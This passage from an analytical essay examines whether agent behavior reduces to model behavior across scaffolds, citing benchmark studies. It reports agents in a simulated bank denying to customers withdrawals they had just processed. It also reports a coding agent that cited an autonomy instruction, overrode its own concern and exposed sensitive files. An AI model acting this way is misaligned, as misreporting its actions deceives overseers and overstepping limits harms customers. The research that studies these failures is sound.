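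If scaffolds simply added or subtracted a fixed number of points, nobody would need to study pairs. One could measure each scaffold's contribution once and correct for it. The position gets its force from interactions, where the value of a scaffold depends on the model inside it. Some invented success rates show the difference:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
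| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The two models have the same average, and scaffold 1 is ten points below the overall average. If the effects merely added up, both models would score 55% with scaffold 1, but model A scores five points higher and model B five points lower. *When Agents Fail* (2026) calls these differences from the additive prediction interaction residuals, and computes them from the rate at which each model-scaffold pair validly completes its tasks. A tester would conclude that A is the better model with scaffold 1 and that B is better with scaffold 2, so the conclusion depends on the scaffold as well as the models. The residuals also depend on which models and scaffolds are compared, so they are not fixed properties of a pair.

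This view depends heavily on how large the interactions between models and scaffolds are in practice. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fitted a purely additive formula to the scores of 20 combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and the formula accounted for 98.9% of the variation. This is weaker support for measuring models and scaffolds separately than it appears, because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers (an overall average, nine for the scaffolds and six for the models). With only 20 results to fit, it would come fairly close even if the interactions were substantial.

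*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends different tests for models and products. Researchers who want to learn about a model should test it in several scaffolds and report how much their conclusions change. Those who want to learn about a product should test the model with the scaffold that users will get, and count the scaffold as part of what they are measuring. Under this advice, researchers can still study models in their own right, but they should show that their findings hold in more than one scaffold.

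Stopping at the model-scaffold pair has some drawbacks. It leaves out the environment, so an engineer who assesses cars for particular roads would still call it incomplete. Ten models and ten scaffolds also make a hundred pairs, and developers keep revising their scaffolds under the same name. And a pair's score doesn't show why the pair performed as it did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* acknowledges that its data cannot identify the mechanism behind the differences it found. Those differences might come entirely from the contexts that each scaffold builds, as the reduction argument suggests, or partly from things the scaffold does without the model.

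### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about which questions are worth asking, and no experiment will settle those. The rest turn on five points of fact:

1. Does a scaffold affect what an agent does only through the model's contexts, or also by acting on the model's outputs and on the world directly?
2. How much does the behavior of a fixed model change when someone changes only the scaffold?
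3. When a system writes the text that its own model later receives, does it produce failures that tests on separate contexts would miss?
4. Are the contexts that agents produce few and regular enough for researchers to sample them in advance?
5. Do findings about how training shapes a model still hold on the contexts that the model meets inside an agent?

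## What a scaffold does outside the context window

Scaffolds do many things besides writing contexts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list prompts, memory and compaction among the things scaffolds manage, but also calls to other models, sampling several answers and majority voting. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adds setting the temperature, the sampling strategy and the limit on output length. A scaffold can do most of these other things without changing the model's context.

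Whether that hurts the reduction argument depends on what its premise means. The premise could be that a scaffold affects the model only through contexts, which is a claim about the probability of the next output. It could also be that a scaffold affects the agent only through contexts, which is a claim about what ends up happening, such as whether a file gets deleted. The way models work supports the first claim, with some exceptions. But the argument needs the second claim to conclude that agent behavior is nothing more than model behavior on some inputs.

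In the trajectory formula, a scaffold supplies text through $f$, but it can also change the model's factor, $\mathrm{model}(y \mid c)$, or the transition rule $g$.

| What the scaffold does | Term that changes | What becomes of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the temperature, length limit or output format | Model | Survives if one records the settings with each context |
| Switches between models | Model | Survives for each model separately |
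| Updates the weights | Model | Fails if it happens during a run |
| Passes on stored activations | Model | Fails, because the text no longer fixes the output probabilities |
| Draws several answers and selects one | $g$ | True of each call, false of the agent |
| Parses, blocks or executes outputs | $g$ | True of each call, false of the agent |

### Sampling settings and forced formats

Sampling software applies a temperature $T$ by raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses a harmful request, and at temperature 1 the model refuses nine times in ten, or at odds of nine to one. At temperature 2 the odds fall to three to one, so the model complies with a quarter of the requests. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 81 to one, and it complies with just over 1%. The context is the same in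 all three cases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) treats this as a safety problem and proposes a sampling method that keeps a model's refusals stable at high temperature while its other answers vary.

A scaffold can also force the output into a format. At each step the software works out which tokens the format allows, gives all others probability zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\alpha(c)} \ \text{ for allowed } x, \qquad \alpha(c) = \sum_{x \text{ allowed}} p(x \mid c).$$

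*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $\alpha$ the feasible mass. The constraint changes little when $\alpha$ is 0.98, but when it is 0.02, the model would almost always have written something else, perhaps the first line of its working, and the rest of the output has to continue from a token the model would rarely have produced.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking changes the prompt, while enforcing changes only how the software picks tokens. On 200 school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% when it could answer freely, 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON (a standard data format), and 55.2% when the software enforced JSON. The change outside the context lowered this model's score about seven times as much as the change inside it. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2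 points to enforcement, and it scored higher when the prompt asked for JSON than when it could answer freely.

Length limits can lower a model's score even more. When Verma raised the limit on Qwen3-8B's answers from 8 tokens to 1,024, its score on a similar test rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. A limit of 8 tokens is unrealistic for mathematics, but the result shows that a model can look incompetent because software cut off its answers.

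The reduction argument can cover all of this, as it covers a change of temperature, if we record the settings next to each context. But a finding about the model at its default settings may not hold at the scaffold's settings. Providers also block some of these settings. Anthropic returns an error when a developer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. It also no longer lets developers force Claude Fable 5.1 to call a tool, though they can still force the arguments of a call to fit a schema.

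A smaller problem is that a model's output also depends on the software and hardware that run it. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, Verma switched between two programs that carry out the same attention calculation (the step in which the network combines information from different tokens). The text changed on more than half of Qwen3-8B's prompts, compared with under 1% when the same program ran again. Reusing cached computation, which adds no information, also changed about half of the outputs. The likely cause is rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks and therefore the rest of the answer, but Verma did not trace it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores from single runs had standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature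 0. Strictly, the fixed function must therefore include the software and hardware as well as the weights, but for most purposes a defender of the argument can treat the difference as noise.

### Other models, new weights and shared activations

Many scaffolds call more than one model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's model layer as a set that may contain several models. If it does, the harness also has to choose which one acts at each step. The premise still holds for each model separately, but the agent's behavior can no longer be reduced to that of a single model. If a scaffold sends routine steps to a small model, a safety test of the large one does not cover those steps, and the large model may have to work from the small one's summaries.

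A scaffold in the narrow sense does not update the model's weights, and de Macedo likewise describes a harness as engineering around the model rather than modification of it. But Guo and colleagues describe systems that use records of deployed runs to update both the model and the harness. If the updates happen between runs, each run still has a fixed model, so the argument applies to that run. If they happen during a run, the weights become part of the state $s_t$, and the same context can get different answers at different times.

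A scaffold can also act outside the context window by sharing activations between agents. As a transformer (the network design behind most language models) processes a context, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token in a KV cache, which it uses to produce each new token. Normally the cache depends only on the context, so keeping it just saves time. But software with access to the network's internals can change what it holds. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one agent's cache to another's, so that the second agent can use the first one's work without receiving any text from it. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, blends one model's cache into another's using a weighted average, and reports accuracy up to 8.6 percentage points higher than that of single models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) extends the method to cases where the receiving model never got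 the sender's input.

In such a system, two calls can have identical text in the context but different output probabilities because another agent processed different documents. This makes even the premise about the model false. A defender could count the cache as part of the input, but an investigator cannot read it or edit it one paragraph at a time as they could with text, and the text log would no longer be enough to replay a failure. These are research systems, however. Developers who rent a model through a commercial interface cannot access its cache, so the premise about the model still holds for their agents.

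### Parsing and executing outputs

The remaining routes act on what the model has already produced, without changing its probabilities. Guo and colleagues point out that the harness has to validate and dispatch a proposed action before it is executed, and may reject it. De Macedo's definition of a harness requires a control that works even if the model doesn't obey, so software that only built contexts would not be a harness.

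Even reading an output involves choices. Verma took a fixed set of answers from Qwen3-8B and extracted the final number from each using three plausible rules. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.4%. A looser rule that searched for phrases and equals signs often picked up a number from the middle of the working, and gave 54.6%. Verma was studying how to grade models, but a scaffold that extracts an answer this way for its next step would pass on the same mistakes.

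A parser can also reject a correct tool call because it is badly formatted. When Verma forced Qwen3-8B's tool calls to fit a schema, the share that the software could parse rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that called the right function with the right arguments rose only from 52% to 57.5%. This is consistent with the scaffold recovering some correct calls that it used to lose, without fixing calls that had the wrong function or arguments.

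The result of a command depends on the computer that runs it. If a test suite needs more memory than the machine has, a command that would pass on a larger machine crashes instead. The crash appears in the model's next context, but the difference began in $g$. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rerun their trials whenever they change the agent's time, memory or tools, but they only regrade the old runs when they change the program that marks the result. This is sensible, because resources affect the run itself.

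### Five attempts with one context

Selection is the clearest case of a scaffold improving an agent without changing any input. Suppose a model solves a particular task 30% of the time. The scaffold calls it five times with the same context, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. All five attempts fail with probability $0.7^5 = 0.168$, so the system succeeds 83% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the general formula, $1-(1-p)^K$ for $K$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$.

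Every call in this example has the same context and the same 30% chance of success. The input distribution is a single context with probability 1, both for the agent that succeeds 30% of the time and for the one that succeeds 83% of the time. The input distribution and the model's behavior on it therefore do not determine how often an agent succeeds.

Other selection rules give different results from the same five answers. If the scaffold picks one at random, the system succeeds 30% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If the question has only two possible answers and the scaffold takes a majority vote, success falls to 16%, because the wrong answer usually gets more votes. If the checker approves every correct answer but also one in five wrong answers, and the scaffold returns the first answer to pass, the system succeeds 64% of the time and returns a wrong answer 30% of the time.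 More attempts would hardly help, because success with this checker cannot exceed 68%.

In practice, most of the difficulty is in the checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that with enough samples a model produced at least one correct answer for more than 95% of its problems. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model chose the answer, the success rate stopped improving at around 100 samples, well below that level. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra samples can make a good answer more likely to appear without making it easier to recognize, so reliable selection needs another source of information, such as test results. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that few fields have such a check, and that a wrong answer can still pass a finite set of tests. Coding agents have better access to such checks than most agents, which is one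 reason not to generalize from them.

The calculation also depends on whether the model has a 30% chance of solving each task, or always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. In the second case, five attempts solve no more tasks than one. A developer cannot tell from a benchmark average alone which case applies.

### Hard contexts that come together

The same sensitivity to averages appears within a single run. Suppose an agent processes invoices in runs of ten, with one model call per invoice. The model always reads printed invoices correctly and always misreads handwritten ones, which make up 10% of a very large pile.

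If the scaffold takes invoices from the pile at random, each of the ten calls has a 90% chance of an easy context, and the chance of a run without errors is $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. If the scaffold first sorts the pile by supplier, so that each run is either all printed or all handwritten, 90% of runs contain no errors. Both designs use the same model and give it the same average distribution of contexts. The total number of misread invoices is also the same, because the few bad runs in the second design contain ten errors each.

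A customer who rejects any batch with an error in it would care a lot about the developer's choice of design. But someone who tested the model on single invoices, in exactly the right proportions, would measure 90% accuracy for both designs and couldn't tell them apart. The scaffold does work through contexts here, so the premise still holds, but "input distribution" has to cover whole sequences of contexts, including which ones tend to occur in the same run. No collection of separate calls contains that information.

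### A bank assistant with five scaffolds

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) experimentally compares changing a model's inputs with intercepting its outputs. Huyut built a simulated bank with a forty-section manual of rules adapted from European Union law on matters such as consumer credit and money laundering. The 156 test cases included requests to withdraw from a loan, disputed payments and questions about someone else's account. Four open models of moderate size each handled every case with each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 episodes. The bank's action tools always succeeded, so a forbidden call took effect unless the scaffold stopped it first.

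A program scored each episode from the actions and messages. It counted a violation when the agent did something forbidden and an over-refusal when it failed to do something required. The table shows the share of cases with neither, and compares each scaffold with an ordinary tool loop that had the full manual in its context.

| Scaffold | Difference from the tool loop | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
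| Tool loop | None | 88.8% |
| Policy by search | Inputs: the model must search for sections of the manual | 87.3% |
| Long memory | Inputs: 80 harmless entries of customer history | 88.5% |
| Pipeline | Both: code does the lookups first, then executes a list of actions from one reply | 90.5% |
| Reviewer | Outputs: a second call to the same model approves or blocks each action and message | 92.1% |

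The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. In 24 cases only the plain loop broke a rule, and in four only the reviewed loop did. Over-refusals stayed almost level (1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it), although Huyut had predicted that it would also block legitimate requests. The main drawback was that the reviewed loop used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The scaffold also gave the agent the reason for each block, so some of the improvement may have come through the agent's next context. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of blocking.

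Results for single models were less uniform. The reviewer raised deepseek-v4-flash's score by 8.3 points but did not improve gemma-4-31b's. For qwen3.8-flash-next, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 11.5 points, 7.6 of which came from replacing the manual with a search tool, which changes the model's inputs. The differences in scaffold effects between models were not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$), so these contrasts are only suggestive.

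None of the five scaffolds fixed the agents' mistakes with dates. Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the agents had to work out from calendar dates whether that time had passed. They handled between 67% and 71% of these cases correctly with every scaffold, and the reviewer made no difference. The reviewer did raise the share of disputed payments handled correctly, which have a thirteen-month limit, from 69% to 88%. Huyut suggests that the reviewer miscounted the same days as the agent because both were the same model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this kind of overlap in its calculations by treating the errors of repeated checks as correlated.

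Huyut concludes that no harness fixes a rule the model cannot compute, which is too strong as a general statement. None of the five scaffolds did the date arithmetic in code. A few lines of code that counted the days and blocked late withdrawals would have enforced the rule even if the model miscounted, and Huyut recommends this kind of control for arithmetic rules.

In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent also denied to the customer what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal, the customer asked for an exception, and the agent replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Two language models labeled the episodes, and their labels were checked against Huyut's own on a sample of 100. The 26% figure may be too high because the customer's second message was scripted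 and assumed that the agent had refused.

These denials were most common in the pipeline, where they made up 41% of violations. There the model wrote its list of actions and then its message to the customer in one reply. In several episodes, it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal, and the scaffold then executed the list. A scaffold that first compared the list with the message could have caught the contradiction.

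### The repaired premise

A defender of the reduction argument can account for everything in Huyut's experiment. The reviewer is another model call, whose context consists of the manual, the conversation and a proposed action, so its verdicts are also model behavior on contexts. The rule that a blocked action doesn't run belongs in $g$ with the permission checks, and so does the selection of one answer from five. The repaired premise is that a scaffold affects each model output only through the context and settings of that call, and that everything else it does is part of the transition rule.

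The repaired premise is true of most current agents. The main exceptions are systems that share caches or update weights during a run. But the premise no longer supports the claim that agent behavior is just model behavior on some input distribution. It supports only what the trajectory formula already implied, that an agent's behavior depends on several terms and a science of models can supply one of them.

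How much the defender has conceded depends on how simple $g$ is. In the example with five attempts, $g$ is one line of code, and anyone who knows the 30% can calculate the 83%. In Huyut's experiment, $g$ was a program that simulated a bank on a fixed date. In a real bank, $g$ would include customers who answer in their own words, staff who act on what the agent tells them, and payment systems that sometimes fail, and no one can read the rules for those in source code.

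The repair also makes it less clear whether the science of models contains the science of agents or the reverse. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from contexts to outputs and an agent as a process that may include many model calls and external actions. Under these definitions, a single model call is the limiting case of an agent, with one call and no external actions. One could therefore say that the science of models is the part of the science of agents that studies one-step agents, and a defender of the argument could not use the formula to object.

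Measuring the terms separately and multiplying them does not always work. The calculation with five attempts works because the attempts are independent and the checker is perfect. With a reviewer, one also needs to know how often it errs on the cases the agent gets wrong. Someone who knew only the reviewer's average rate of catching mistakes would have forecast fewer late withdrawals, but the reviewer did not improve the handling of those cases at all.

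## How much a change of scaffold alters a fixed model's behavior

The trajectory formula does not specify how much a scaffold matters. How useful model tests are to people who build agents depends on the size of this effect. Several research groups have measured it by changing only the software around a fixed model. Their results range from no detectable difference to an increase of almost 50 percentage points in how often an agent does harm.

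### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 2,617 questions to each of six models, once in a direct call and once through each of three scaffolds. The questions came from four safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and another tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A third mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, to test whether a model refuses too little or too much. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, by making the user's view clear before asking for the model's opinion. Gringras discarded 2,696 empty or faulty records and analyzed the remaining 60,112 answers.

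The first scaffold, based on ReAct, gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching its own prompt. The second had the model criticize its own draft answer and then let it revise the draft once. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call.

On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The ReAct result is a weak test of tool use because the model called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 logged runs. In the others, the scaffold called the model once, with some extra text in the system prompt.

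The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows the change from the direct call in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
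| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No valid data |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models moved by only 0.4 points, so someone who read only the average would miss these changes.

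Gringras suggests a possible explanation, which is that the model writes the sub-questions itself and sometimes copies the user's politics or opinions into them. Opus did this for half of the questions. It gave non-sycophantic answers to 19% of those and to 46% of the rest. Llama 4 did it for only a quarter, with a similar gap between the two groups. This is a correlation, and the questions on which a model copies the user's opinions may already be harder.

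Some of Opus's overall loss came from unreadable answers rather than from its opinions. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the scoring program could not find a choice in it, which happened in 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers to multiple-choice questions. Leaving out these answers reduces its loss on those questions from 14.7 points to 10.7.

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the answers each factor accounts for. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the type of scaffold for 0.5%. This makes scaffolds look unimportant, but each answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and on such data even a large effect accounts for little of the variation. Suppose a scaffold used for half of the answers lowers the safe rate from 80% to 60%. The two rates are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.7, so the scaffold's share of the variance is

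$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.7 \times 0.3} = 4.8\%.$$

By the same measure, the choice of model accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in Gringras's data, which would not justify treating the six models as interchangeable. The benchmark's share is high mainly because some question sets are much harder than others. In direct calls, the models gave safe answers to 91% of the stereotype questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions. DeepSeek's results on the misconceptions benchmark differed by 47.5 points between the best and worst of the four setups.

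### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice. In an invented example of a stereotype question, a passage mentions a nurse and a builder, and the model must choose whether the nurse forgot to pay a bill, the builder did, or the answer "cannot be determined". The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the third option is correct. When map-reduce splits the question, one of the calls might receive only "Who probably forgot to pay?" and answer with a guess. The final call receives the full question and its options, but also that guess.

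To check for this, Gringras logged the sub-calls of three models. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step and 75 of the 150 inputs to the final step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls in between. Many of the questions without options at the splitting step never had any. With map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on stereotype questions that the passage didn't answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

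Gringras then put the options back into each of those calls for 200 questions on stereotypes and misconceptions. The last column shows how much of the loss this recovered. Opus, for example, lost 32 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 29 of them.

| Model | Safe, direct call | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
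| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the reduction argument. If map-reduce changed the answers by changing the contexts, restoring the lost text should reverse the change. It did so at least partly for four of the models.

Some of the recovery may come from an instruction to consider the options, which Gringras also added. The restored contexts still differed from the direct call, because the model received sub-questions in some calls and its own earlier answers in the last one. The remaining loss is therefore no evidence against the argument. Llama 4 may have lost its 7.5 points because of the splitting itself, and with 200 questions the test could easily have missed a true recovery of a few points.

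The reduction argument implies the same behavior only when the contexts are the same, so no result in that table could have refuted it. The experiment tests the more useful claim that researchers can find which part of the context caused a change in behavior.

A second experiment by Gringras better isolates the effect of the text. It used a chain of four calls and varied only how insistently the instructions told the model to check its answers for bias. With the mildest instructions, all six models stayed within four points of their direct scores on the stereotype questions. With the most insistent ones, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the lost accuracy was on questions that the passage did answer, because the models more often said that the passage didn't settle them. The number of calls stayed the same, so the wording must have caused the difference.

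### Similar scores at very different costs

Studies of coding agents often find that the scaffold affects token use far more than the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by zero to eight percentage points, and with so few tasks even eight points could be chance. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffold Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used 1,147,740, about 40 times as many.

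The 40-fold figure may be too high. Goose's total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that sends its instructions, tool definitions and history with every call. Vats and Golev took that total from Goose's own count, which doesn't separate input from output and may leave out text that Goose sent more than once. They mention differences in token counting as one possible cause of the gap.

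The study also found that some kinds of failure occurred with particular scaffolds, whichever model they ran. OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution in six runs with one model and eight with the other, while the other two scaffolds never did. OpenCode's runs often hit the time limit, partly because it had no turn limit to stop them sooner.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues ran one open model in 35 successive releases of a single scaffold, Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code, and gave each release the same 50 software bugs twice. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. Tokens per task rose by more than 70% between the first nine releases and the latest ones.

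One scaffold release used 52% more tokens than the release from the day before, though both fixed 26% of the bugs. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. The project's automated tests all passed because none of them measured token use. Users who notice that an agent has got worse after an update usually blame the model.

Some of the 16-point spread in bugs fixed must be due to chance, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute it to differences between the releases. Two runs of the same release on the same bug disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies that chance alone gives each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would differ by about ten points on average.

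Gundlach and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. They predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of a run, then added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

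This does not show that scaffolds matter more than models for what an agent can do. Better models usually cost more, so accounting for price before comparing models removes some of the difference between them. Most of the comparisons are also between one general-purpose scaffold and a specialist scaffold for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that a different baseline would have given different results.

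### Harm from coding agents

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents do damage. Each of its 212 tasks contains a risk, such as leaking a password or deleting protected data, and a program checks whether the damage happened. Each task also has a harmless version. A task counts toward an agent's score only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts, so an agent cannot appear safe just because it is incompetent. The researchers tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds.

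Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and on 77.0% with Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks with each scaffold. A task counts as harmful if any of four runs does harm, which makes the gap look wider. If all the tasks were equally risky, the two figures would correspond to harm in 8% and 31% of single runs, which is still a large difference.

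Feng and colleagues attribute some of the harm to instructions that the scaffold puts in the context. Codex's system prompt includes an instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and mini-SWE-agent's does not. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 to make internal customer files downloadable without a login. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It then cited Codex's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published the release. In another Codex run, Kimi-K3 reasoned that this instruction did not justify ignoring safety, and stopped.

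The researchers switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox so that the agents could work without waiting for a person. This removed some of the main ways those scaffolds could have blocked a harmful action. The measured differences therefore probably reflect the contexts and tools more than they would in ordinary use.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold matters more for the safety of stronger models, because those models more often did harm on a task with one scaffold and avoided it with another. That difference may mostly arise because a scaffold can change which tasks go wrong only if the model avoids harm on a fair number of them. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did harm on 89% to 98% of tasks, depending on the scaffold, which left little room for the scaffold to make a difference. Overall harm rates also show no clear link between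 a model's strength and the scaffold's effect. Between their best and worst scaffolds, the two weaker models varied by 8 and 11 percentage points, and the stronger ones, apart from GLM-5.3, by 6 to 15.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different outcomes. Two agents can both fix a bug even if one sends 20 times as much text to the model, and a pass rate does not measure that difference. A scaffold can also change how much harm an agent does without changing how often it succeeds. GLM-5.3 was equally competent with Codex and mini-SWE-agent, so a test of competence alone would have found no effect of the scaffold.

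The range of scaffolds compared matters at least as much. Successive releases of Qwen Code share most of their code, so comparing them covers only a narrow range. Gringras's scaffolds are simple, lack retrieval and long-term memory, and make only a few calls per question, so they provide little evidence about errors that build up over many steps. *Inside the Scaffold* describes designs that include a simple loop that retries until the tests pass and a tree search over possible fixes. Comparing those two could show a much larger effect than comparing two versions of the loop.

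The largest effect comes from a scaffold built for small models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested their own scaffold against three existing ones, using models that can run on a laptop. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best of the others. The existing scaffolds were designed for much larger models, and 53 of their 54 runs with this model stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes. A larger model would probably have kept going without help, so the same change of scaffold should matter less for it.

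A scaffold can also lower a model's score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that, in a test where a model has to write one missing function, models scored higher in a single direct call than in a scaffold with a limit of ten steps. The direct call included the relevant file, while the agent had to find and open it first. One model's scaffold score caught up with its direct-call score when the limit rose to 75 steps, so the estimated effect of this scaffold depends on its step limit.

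Averaging over models shrinks the estimate when the effects have opposite signs. In Gringras's data, the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy is 0.4 points averaged across models but 18.8 points for Llama 4. Studies that report each model separately tend to give larger figures. Wang and Huang mention a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA that found differences of up to 28 points for the same model.

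### Why a large effect is compatible with the argument

The reduction argument allows a model to behave very differently under different scaffolds, because they build different contexts. Models can react strongly even to the format of a question. When Gringras replaced multiple-choice sycophancy questions with open-ended ones, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, although some of that rise may come from the different scoring method. A scaffold could have an effect of that size just by changing the format.

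To refute the claim about the model, researchers would have to show that the same tokens and settings produce different output probabilities in two scaffolds, beyond what rounding and hardware can explain. None of these studies tested for this. A small effect from changing the scaffold would not confirm the claim either, since the two scaffolds might build similar contexts or the test might not be sensitive enough.

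A large effect could come through the contexts or through the transition rule, and most of the comparisons cannot separate the two because they replace the whole scaffold. One experiment by Wang and Huang comes closer. When the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks the files on disk and rejects the report if something is missing. Switching off most of its checks at the end of a task lowered the average score by 0.152, and adding the same instruction to the task text in every version did not close the gap. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from enforcing the checks, although a rejection also reaches the model's next context, as it did with the reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank.

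### Predicting one combination from others

Because a scaffold's effect depends on the model, tests of some model-scaffold pairs can only partly predict how other pairs will behave. If each scaffold had the same effect on every model, 15 measurements would be enough to predict all 55 combinations of Feng and colleagues' 11 models and five scaffolds. Those 15 would cover every model with one scaffold, and one model with each of the other four scaffolds.

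Such a prediction can be badly wrong, as it would have been for GLM-5.3. For the other eight models that Feng and colleagues tested with both scaffolds, moving from mini-SWE-agent to Codex changed the rate of harm by between −5.2 and +4.5 points, with an average of +0.8. Adding that average to GLM-5.3's rate of 28.4% with mini-SWE-agent gives a prediction of about 29% with Codex, but the actual rate was 77.0%.

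Model rankings can be just as unreliable across scaffolds. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two scaffolds on the GAIA benchmark, a pair of models had a 58% chance of keeping the same order, close to the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. On the SciCode benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same. A buyer who chooses a model from a leaderboard may therefore choose badly if their own scaffold differs from the one used to produce the scores.

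A scaffold's effect can depend on the model for at least two reasons, both consistent with the argument that scaffolds act only through the context window. First, models can respond differently to the same text, as might happen with Codex's instruction to keep going. Second, models write part of their own context, so the same scaffold can give two models different contexts. For example, Opus and Llama 4 received the same instructions for splitting a question, but Opus copied the user's opinions into its sub-questions about twice as often.

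A defender of the argument can say that someone who had tested GLM-5.3 on the contexts Codex builds could have predicted its behavior with Codex. That is probably right, but the tester would need those contexts. Logs from another model running in Codex would supply the system prompt and the tool definitions, but not the text GLM-5.3 would have written in earlier calls.

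## When the system writes its own inputs

The reduction argument explains an agent's behavior by the contexts the model receives. But those contexts contain the model's own earlier commands, notes and mistakes, along with the environment's responses. The distribution of contexts is therefore partly a result of the behavior it is meant to explain.

The trajectory formula makes this dependence explicit. Let $P_t(s)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ just before call $t$. Then

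$$P_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s}\sum_{y} P_t(s)\;\mathrm{model}\big(y \mid f(s)\big)\; g(s' \mid s, y).$$

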